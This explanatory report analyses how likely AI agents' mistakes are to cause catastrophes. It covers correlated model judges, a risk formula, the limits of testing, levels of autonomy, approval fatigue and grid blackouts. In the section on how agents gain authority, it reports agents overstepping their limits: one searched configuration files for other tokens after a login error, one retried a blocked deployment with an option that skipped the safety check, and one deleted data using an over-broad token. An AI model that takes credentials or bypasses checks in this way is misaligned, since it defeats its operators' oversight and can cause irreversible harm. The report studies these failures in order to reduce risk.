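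A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges, *ρ*, into a number of independent votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges. With three judges and an average correlation of 0.56, it gives about 1.4 votes. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the majority did slightly worse than the average judge (68% against 71%).

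Part of the correlation could come from faulty answer keys, since good judges will all be marked wrong on the same items when the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker models. This result is less reassuring for the three strong judges, because they make few errors and a few bad labels could account for a larger share of them.

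Larger panels have a similar problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine models from seven families are worth about two independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) finds that 21 judges are worth about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) also puts 32 judges at about two votes when counting only right and wrong answers, though its other measures give between two and seven. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

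Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This may conflict with the other results less than it seems to. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors either checker makes, two independent checkers that each err 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

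Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent votes, but the weaker models also make more mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

### Models that check models

Many companies have a model check an agent's work instead of holding a vote. Shared errors weaken this check too. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

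Models find their own errors even harder to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They were more likely to accept their own, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer. A separate copy of the same model therefore gives a weak second opinion, even if it starts with a clean context and isn't told whose work it is checking.

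A model from another company should usually be a better checker than another copy, but it needs different information as well as different training. If the utility's database has no record that the power line is worn, three models from three companies could all approve the overload, and the operator would learn nothing about the line from their agreement. A temperature sensor on the line or an engineer sent to look at it could reveal the problem.

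## From an error rate to the chance of a catastrophe

To estimate how often an agent's mistakes will cause a catastrophe, an operator needs four numbers:

- *N*, the number of consequential decisions the agent makes in a year
- *p*, the chance that such a decision is a harmful wrong action
- *m*, the chance that the safeguards miss a wrong action
- *c*, the chance that a wrong action the safeguards missed turns out to be catastrophic

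The expected number of catastrophes a year is *N* × *p* × *m* × *c*. "Catastrophe" can mean whatever the operator most needs to prevent, such as a day-long blackout in a large city. A higher threshold, such as Google DeepMind's "severe harm", lowers *c* but doesn't change the other three numbers.

Rabanser and colleagues compute their safety score with a shorter formula from 1981, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. The score describes how an agent behaves on a typical task, but an operator's yearly risk also depends on how many decisions the agent makes and on any safeguards between the agent and the equipment.

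The figures in this table are illustrative. The second column shows the same company after it has bought a better agent and given it more to do.

| | Original agent | Better agent, more work |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (*N*) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of a wrong action (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Wrong actions a year | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that safeguards miss one (*m*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
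| Wrong actions that get through a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that one of these is catastrophic (*c*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophes a year | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With the original agent, the company could expect one catastrophe in a thousand years. If a thousand companies ran similar agents, they could expect about one a year between them.

The better agent makes a tenth as many errors per decision but a hundred times as many decisions, so the risk is ten times as high. Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, but that claim is only about *p*, and *N* may well rise as *p* falls.

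The second column probably understates the risk from the better agent, because it assumes the safeguards remain as effective as before. If the safeguard is a person who reviews decisions for 2,000 hours a year, that person can spend 12 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, but only about 7 seconds on each of a million.

### When errors and safeguards share a cause

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the operator measures each one on the errors that got past the previous stage. A company is more likely to take its figures from separate tests. It might plant 100 obvious mistakes, find that its checker catches 99, and set *m* at 1 in 100.

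A common-cause failure would make that figure far too low. Suppose that one of the original agent's ten wrong actions a year happens because a maintenance record is missing, and that the checker relies on the same records. The checker will then approve that action. It still catches 99% of the other nine, so about 1.09 wrong actions a year get through instead of 0.1, and the risk is almost eleven times the estimate. A checker that missed only a tenth as many of the other errors would reduce the risk by only about 7%.

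The same cause can affect the last factor. An agent is most likely to overload a worn line on an evening of very high demand, when the grid has little capacity to spare. If one in ten of those overloads is catastrophic, rather than one in 100, the company should expect a catastrophe about once every ten years, instead of its original estimate of once every thousand years.

Testing may not reveal that failures are linked. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote on each output and individually fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. Suppose joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

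### The rule of three

A simple piece of statistics limits what any clean record can prove. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need a clean record that would be a fluke, with a chance of 5% or less, if the rate were that high. The limit is therefore the value of *p* for which

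(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes *n* trials with no failures, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show at that confidence level that an agent errs less than once in a million decisions, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

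Confirming a limit of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would take about 342 years. The company in the example also couldn't confirm its rate of 0.001 catastrophes a year by waiting, because that would take about 3,000 years without one.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that the trials resemble the job. Strictly speaking, an operator who replaces the agent's model has to start counting trials again.

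### What clean records leave open

Butler and Finelli considered systems that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that testers would wait an average of ten billion hours for the first failure, which is 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. They then asked whether finding and fixing bugs would be quicker. For six experimental programs, they extended the trend in failure rates to estimate how long it would take to find the last bug that needed removing. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

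The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

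Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it lasts the next 9,000 is one in ten. Justifying more confidence requires strong evidence from before the test. A developer's past success gives limited help. If all of its last eight systems met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth will is 90%, far from the near-certainty that the standard requires.

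In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Human drivers in America caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. The same hundred cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

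The three papers are about rare failures. None of them denies that testing can establish an error rate of one in 1,000, and an operator who needs only that level of assurance can get it with relatively little testing.

### Faster evidence

One way around the limit is to count something more common than the catastrophe. When the RAND report appeared, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates with 95% confidence. In the formula, this means measuring *p* for driverless cars and assuming that *c* is the same as for human drivers. This works if driverless cars crash in much the same ways as people do, which is plausible for cars but less so for a new kind of agent.

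Driverless cars now have a real record of this sort. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The fleet covered that distance much sooner than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars could have. But it did so in a service already open to the public, on city streets that Waymo had mapped beforehand.

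Waymo's figures for Atlanta show how much harder it is to measure rare events. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles there. An average driver would have had only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had had none, an average driver would also have had none about 30% of the time by luck.

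An electricity company could count its agent's near misses by logging every dangerous command that a safeguard blocks. In the illustrative example, it would log about ten a year, compared with one catastrophe in a thousand years. The company could use the log to estimate *p* well, but would learn little about *m*, because the log would omit any dangerous command that the safeguard wrongly classified as safe.

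Simulation can produce trials much faster than real operation. Butler and Finelli concede that testers could establish very high reliability for a system that acts rarely, if they could test it much faster than real time. Agents may fit this description better than the flight controls Butler and Finelli had in mind, which respond at least ten times a second. If a simulated grid decision takes a minute, a thousand copies of an agent could make 3 million decisions in about two days.

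But the simulator won't include faults that nobody has recorded. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) argues that only testing validates our understanding of the real world, including the people who operate the system. The simulation also needs a judge to decide whether each decision was right. If the judge wrongly approves one bad decision in a hundred, its mistakes may fall on the same rare cases as the agent's, and 3 million apparent successes would then be much weaker evidence than they seem.

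Engineers also know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, objected that earlier estimates of the mileage needed had ignored this. They proposed a cautious statistical method that combines road-test results with what developers can already justify believing about the system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, but noted that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining it. A researcher who had worked on the problem wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on initial confidence in the system. Engineers do not yet have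 much basis for such confidence in agents built on language models.

The remaining option is mathematical proof. According to a NASA page, nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion, so developers of life-critical systems have "no choice" but to use formal methods, which specify and check software mathematically. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Nobody designed large language models that way, so the realistic target for proof is a small program between the agent and the controls it operates.

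Such a program might block any command that would push a line above its rated current. Engineers could plausibly prove that it always does so, but not that the rating is still right for a line that has worn out. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong.

### Targets in other industries

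Other industries set very different limits, partly because some count failures per hour of running and others count failures per *demand*, meaning per occasion when a safety system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown. The figures in this table for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants are from Littlewood and Strigini (1993). The last column applies the rule of three.

| Setting | Limit on failures | Clean record needed to show it |
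|---|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft, catastrophic failures | 1 in a billion per hour | 342,000 years |
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 in a trillion per hour | 342 million years |
| Industrial safety equipment, strictest level | 1 in 100,000 per demand | 300,000 demands |
| Safety software in British nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 per demand, as the best that designers may assume | 30,000 demands |

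The aviation figure is less extreme than it looks. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to an estimate mentioned by Littlewood and Strigini. But the official requirement excluded software faults. The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical limit on errors, because no available method was considered reliable enough to estimate them. Regulators relied instead on good practice and documentation.

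It would therefore be unfair to require statistical proof for AI agents when there was none for airliner software. But aircraft engineers had other reasons for confidence. They could keep designs simple and change them gradually, so most of a new system had already been proven in service. An agent built on a new language model is neither simple nor a small change from a proven system.

The figure for industrial control comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the international standard IEC 61508. The standard's strictest grade, SIL 4, covers a range from one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands to one in 100,000, and they give the stricter end. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard recommends statistical testing at this level but also notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

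The British nuclear rule is the most useful model for agents. It limits how much designers may rely on software, however good they think the software is. If the plant needs a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands, they have to get the extra protection from something separate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend more generally that engineers arrange a program's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be almost perfect. In the formula, that means accepting a modest *p* and working on *N*, *m* and *c*.

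Nobody has set a comparable standard for mistakes by AI agents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a company it calls RobotCorp. The safety case caps the probability of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000, and allots half of that to scheming by the agent and half to mistakes. It covers only the scheming half and leaves the 1 in 40,000 for mistakes to a separate safety case outside the project.

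### Why a benchmark score is not *p*

Using a published failure rate for *p* would overstate the risk, because most failed tasks harm nobody. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the tasks on a benchmark. With the other figures from the first column, a *p* of 20% gives 0.2 catastrophes a year, or one every five years. If only one failure in 1,000 is a harmful action, the answer becomes one catastrophe in 5,000 years. The estimate therefore depends on the share of failures that are harmful, which the benchmark did not measure.

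Benchmark error rates are also counted per task, and a task may involve dozens of decisions, or none that would matter outside the test. The mix of tasks in a benchmark differs from the mix on the job, which can change the error rate because agents tend to fail some kinds of task every time. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

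Records of broken rules are closer to the input the formula requires, but the samples are small. If a model had broken no serious rule in the 130 ordinary airline runs that Rabanser and colleagues gave it (five for each task), we could conclude from the rule of three only that its rate of serious violations was below about 2.3%. At 10,000 decisions a year, a rate near that limit would mean about 230 serious violations. The true limit is higher, because the five runs of each task are not independent.

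An operator can estimate *p* better by testing the agent on the operator's own past decisions and having experts mark which of the agent's errors would have caused harm. A few thousand decisions would be enough to tell whether *p* is nearer to one in 100 or one in 1,000.

### The least certain factor

*c* is the hardest of the four factors to estimate. The company can count decisions from its logs, estimate *p* from trials, and estimate *m* by planting errors, although this last estimate will leave out the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But catastrophes are too rare to count, and each depends on the details of its setting. Even people who have just watched an error get through can misjudge how bad it is, as PocketOS's founder did when he believed his backups were gone.

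Google DeepMind argues that severe harm from mistakes is unlikely, largely because dangerous settings are rare. This amounts to saying that *c* is close to zero in most settings, though Shah and colleagues don't put a number on it. If *c* for severe harm were one in a billion, the better agent in the table would cause such harm once in a billion years, and even a much worse error rate would hardly matter. If *c* were one in 100, severe harm would happen about once a century at each company that used such an agent.

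Uncertainties in *p*, *m* and *c* also multiply. If each could be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the company's figure of 0.001 catastrophes a year could be anything from one in a million years to one every year. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers should at least work out how their conclusions change under the worst plausible figures. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of British defence research, argues that such estimates don't suit every piece of software, but that where they do, they help people find ways to reduce risk that they might otherwise miss.

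The formula is most useful for this when the operator applies it to each kind of decision separately. An average *c* of one in 100 might describe a company where every error is slightly dangerous, or one where errors in 100 of the 10,000 decisions could easily black out a city and errors in the other 9,900 never could. The second company could keep a person in charge of those 100 decisions, leave the other 99% to the agent, and remove nearly all of the risk from the agent's errors.

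## How agents come to hold high-stakes authority

An operator who wants a person to make the most dangerous decisions has to control what the agent can do alone. What it can do alone depends on several settings, which different people may have chosen at different times. A credential, such as a password or token, lets the agent into a system, and the agent's tools determine what it can do there. A spending limit caps the size of a transaction. A standing approval lets the agent repeat a kind of action without asking again.

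Some grants of authority are narrow. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its permission expires. The token in the PocketOS deletion gave much broader authority than its owner realised.

Approval settings can be just as specific. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run computing jobs. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it always needs permission to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because otherwise it could change its own permission settings.

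According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, set up blanket rules for convenience, such as letting it run any Python script. Such a rule approves almost anything, since a script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

Agents also pick up authority that nobody meant to give them. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent ran into a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, so it tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and lists it separately from honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges how much an action will affect, though one accident can involve both.

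### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the role left to the user. The last column applies these levels to the agent that runs a power grid.

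| Level | User's role | On the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An engineer plans the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The engineer and the agent share the work, and the engineer can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but asks the engineer for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or when an action needs sign-off |
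| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and the engineer can only read the logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but little agency. An agent's authority depends on both. A level 5 agent that only reads electricity meters can do little damage, while a level 4 agent could black out a city if nobody had put the relevant switch on the list of actions that need approval.

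Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for example by requiring a very capable agent to ask before every action. They also recognise that an approver may start to approve requests without properly reviewing them, in which case level 4 differs little from level 5.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a newer scale, which reserves its highest level for agents that can pass authority to other agents.

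### Who answers for the agent

When a manager delegates a job to an employee, the employee usually becomes answerable for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that delegation to AI agents also has to settle who holds authority and who is responsible. Its proposals are conceptual and it reports no experiments.

An engineer who could lose her job over a blackout has a reason to check the maintenance log before she acts. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that the consequences of an AI agent's mistakes fall instead on the people and institutions around it. The prospect of blame encourages people to look for mistakes they could foresee, though it can't prevent those that nobody could have foreseen.

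Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a utility's agent delegates demand forecasting to a second agent, which delegates weather data collection to a third. The engineer who started the job can't realistically audit the third agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. Since an agent has no money of its own, its owner would presumably have to accept the liability. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that each agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, so the weather agent would get no access to the utility's switches.

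Tomašev and colleagues propose matching an agent's permissions to the stakes. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. But they warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame.

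### How people use agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how much authority people grant AI agents. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from customers who connect their own software to Claude, then had Claude rate each call's risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find.

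About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Many of these were probably minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

These figures are reassuring about ordinary use but are weak evidence about high-stakes use. They are a model's estimates, and Anthropic often can't tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering. A person can also be involved without approving each action. People were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

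Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among experienced users the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

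Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though people who keep using an agent may have been more trusting from the start. Watching protects less against irreversible actions than advance approval does. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even an attentive supervisor would probably have been too late to stop it.

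### How people stop checking

Automation bias and approval fatigue can reduce supervision to a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Careful users would also accept most requests if most were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know which requests users should have refused.

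In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

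The group with standing rules did worst, letting through 148 of the 245 overreaching actions its 35 members faced, or 60%. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 when the agent asked. People who judged every action separately let through roughly 40%, about 20 percentage points less.

The group with standing rules saw fewer requests (10.9 on average, compared with 18), so being asked too often can't explain the difference. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off most of the decisions. They may also have assumed their rules had already dealt with the worst actions. Yan cautions that the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature made people less careful. Some participants may simply have liked the extra actions, and trained engineers might do better with real equipment at stake.

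Even so, a miss rate of 40% is 40 times the 1% assumed for the original agent in the formula *N* × *p* × *m* × *c*. With *m* at 40% and the other figures unchanged, the company should expect a catastrophe once every 25 years instead of once every thousand.

Software can make the problem worse by learning from approvals. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a tool that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user. In one test, after a simulated user approved 19 out of 20 requests, the tool inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins. It stopped asking about low-risk plans but still asked about security-sensitive files. A tired user who approves everything would produce the same record as a satisfied one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners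 and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depended partly on trust and time pressure.

Another response is to have a model approve the agent's actions. In Anthropic's test, its automated approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers the approver a clear improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent act without review, but not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

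### Pressure to widen authority

People also have practical reasons to stop requiring approval for an agent's decisions. An agent that makes a decision in one second and then waits five minutes for a person to approve it spends more than 99% of its time waiting, and the reviewer has to be paid. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to add to the pressure, because agents that skip expensive safety checks can offer lower prices and faster service. They want some checks, such as those on financial transactions, to be compulsory so that nobody can gain an advantage by skipping them. Armed forces face similar competitive pressure from their rivals.

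Routine success makes wider authority seem reasonable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours, but notes that this isn't directly comparable with how long agents run in practice. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to give an agent more authority where mistakes are dangerous.

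Authority can be hard to take back from agents, because people lose practice once agents do the routine work. A utility whose engineers no longer balance the grid themselves couldn't easily return the job to them after an accident. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent could have done, so that they keep their skills.

### Whether better agents reduce total risk

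An agent that made fewer harmful mistakes would be safer if nothing else changed. The offsetting argument is that people respond to a better agent by trusting it with more. If they give it more decisions, that alone can cancel the gain from fewer errors per decision. They may also give it larger decisions and check them less.

Suppose a new agent makes a tenth as many errors per decision as the old one. Its operator gives it three times as many decisions, including riskier ones, so an error is twice as likely to be catastrophic. The reviewer relaxes and misses twice the share of errors. These changes, none of which would look reckless by itself, together multiply the risk by 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, which slightly more than cancels the tenfold improvement.

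Road-safety researchers have studied a similar effect, called risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat-belt laws generally found a much smaller effect, and the laws did save lives.

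This suggests that the offset for AI agents might be only partial too. It could be larger than for drivers, though, because a company can multiply an agent's decisions a hundredfold within weeks and leave much of the harm to other people, while a driver shares the danger and can drive only so many miles. An offset is also more likely if operators extend authority in line with an agent's capability, because Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much more slowly than capability. None of this shows that total harm has risen. To find out, someone would have to count accidents at the same organisations before and after they adopted better agents.

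The best reply to the offsetting argument is that institutions can make authority depend on proven reliability. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body evidence that an agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and certify its maximum level, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or setting changed. Tomašev and colleagues would cap the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust, and automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if its record suddenly got worse.

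Such rules could stop authority from growing faster than the evidence, but they would need to distinguish between kinds of evidence. If an agent makes 3,000 payments under $100 without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate on such payments below about one in 1,000. That record is very weak evidence about payments of $1 million. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

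A certificate also can't control how people use the agent. If an engineer approves every request without reading it, an agent certified for level 4 in practice works at level 5. And the institution would have to keep refusing wider authority to an agent that had made no visible mistakes, even while competitors were granting that authority to their own agents.

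## Power grids and other infrastructure

A mistake on a power grid can affect people hundreds of miles away, because each failure changes the load on the equipment still working. When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying moves at once to other lines. If that overloads a neighbouring line, a monitoring device called a protective relay, which can act within a fraction of a second, disconnects that line before the current damages it. Its load then moves as well, and the next line may overload.

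Operators guard against such cascades by keeping enough spare capacity to withstand the loss of any one component. Suppose three lines are each rated to carry 100 megawatts (MW) and share a load of 180 MW, or 60 MW each. If one disconnects, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within their ratings. But if one of those two can actually carry only 80 MW, it fails as well, leaving the last line to carry all 180 MW, well above its rating. An agent that checked this arrangement against the ratings would have found nothing wrong.

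### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a cascading failure cut power to an area of the American Midwest and Northeast and Ontario with about 50 million people, according to the investigators' *Interim Report* (2003). No AI agent caused that blackout or the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but both show how a grid behaves when its operators don't know its true state.

The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The main events were these:

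1. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour.
2. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall, and their relays disconnected them. Each line was carrying less than its rated current.
3. The power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and began to disconnect too.
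4. At about 4:06 another major line disconnected, because its relay mistook heavy load and low voltage for a short circuit. Within about seven minutes the cascade had spread across eight states and Ontario.

The regional coordinator, which should have noticed the problem from outside, was also missing information. Its main diagnostic program was not working for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst forgot to turn its automatic updates back on after correcting a fault in it.

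The Task Force sorted the causes into inadequacies in four areas: understanding of the system, awareness of its current state, tree trimming, and diagnostic support from the coordinators. At least three of these could have led an agent to make mistakes. It would have taken the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine, and it would have trusted line ratings that assumed the ground under the wires was clear. FirstEnergy's operators also discounted phone calls from people who could see that something was wrong, because their own screens looked normal, and an agent might not have received those calls at all.

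Many of the meter readings kept arriving after the alarms stopped. An agent that routinely compared the readings with the alarms could have noticed the contradiction sooner than a busy person would.

The operators' mistake was to do nothing, even when the only remedy left was probably to cut off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron. An agent with the goal of keeping the power on would have had to deliberately black out part of a city, on evidence that its alarm feed did not support.

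### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most significant power system event in Europe in over two decades (*28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). In its final report the following March, ENTSO-E's expert panel attributed the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026).

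This cascade spread mainly through rising voltage. Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage gets too high, and some of those that disconnected had been helping to hold it down, so the voltage rose further and more disconnected. About half an hour earlier, operators had calmed the oscillations by measures such as bringing more lines into service. This was a sensible response to the problem they could see, but it also raised the voltage, bringing the grid closer to the level at which generators disconnect.

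The trade publication Digital Substation puts the length of the cascade at about 90 seconds, which is too short for anyone to investigate a grid, decide which customers to cut off and get approval. In Ohio, an hour passed between the first tree contact and the point where the blackout became hard to stop, which was long enough for a well-informed person to act. Human approval can therefore stop an agent from putting a grid in a dangerous state, but only automatic equipment is fast enough to contain a cascade once it has begun.

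### What AI systems may do in 2026

Language models in grid control rooms mostly give advice. EPRI, a research institute that works for the electricity industry, describes one example in *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). The assistant, called aLLarMa, answers operators' questions about alarms in plain English, and a recent update added "basic suggested actions". EPRI says the design keeps operational data separate from the model and eliminates hallucinations (invented facts). That could stop the model from making up a meter reading, but it could still suggest the wrong action when every reading is correct.

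Choi's *Control room of the future* describes a similar alarm tool from a US national laboratory. The tool's role includes helping operators and automating repetitive tasks. Another laboratory is testing Amazon's AI tools in its own operations centre to augment human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

Agents have more freedom in planning offices. EPRI's Raphson creates a "swarm" of agents that set up simulations, fix basic problems in them and write reports. An engineer approves the scope of the work and reviews the results.

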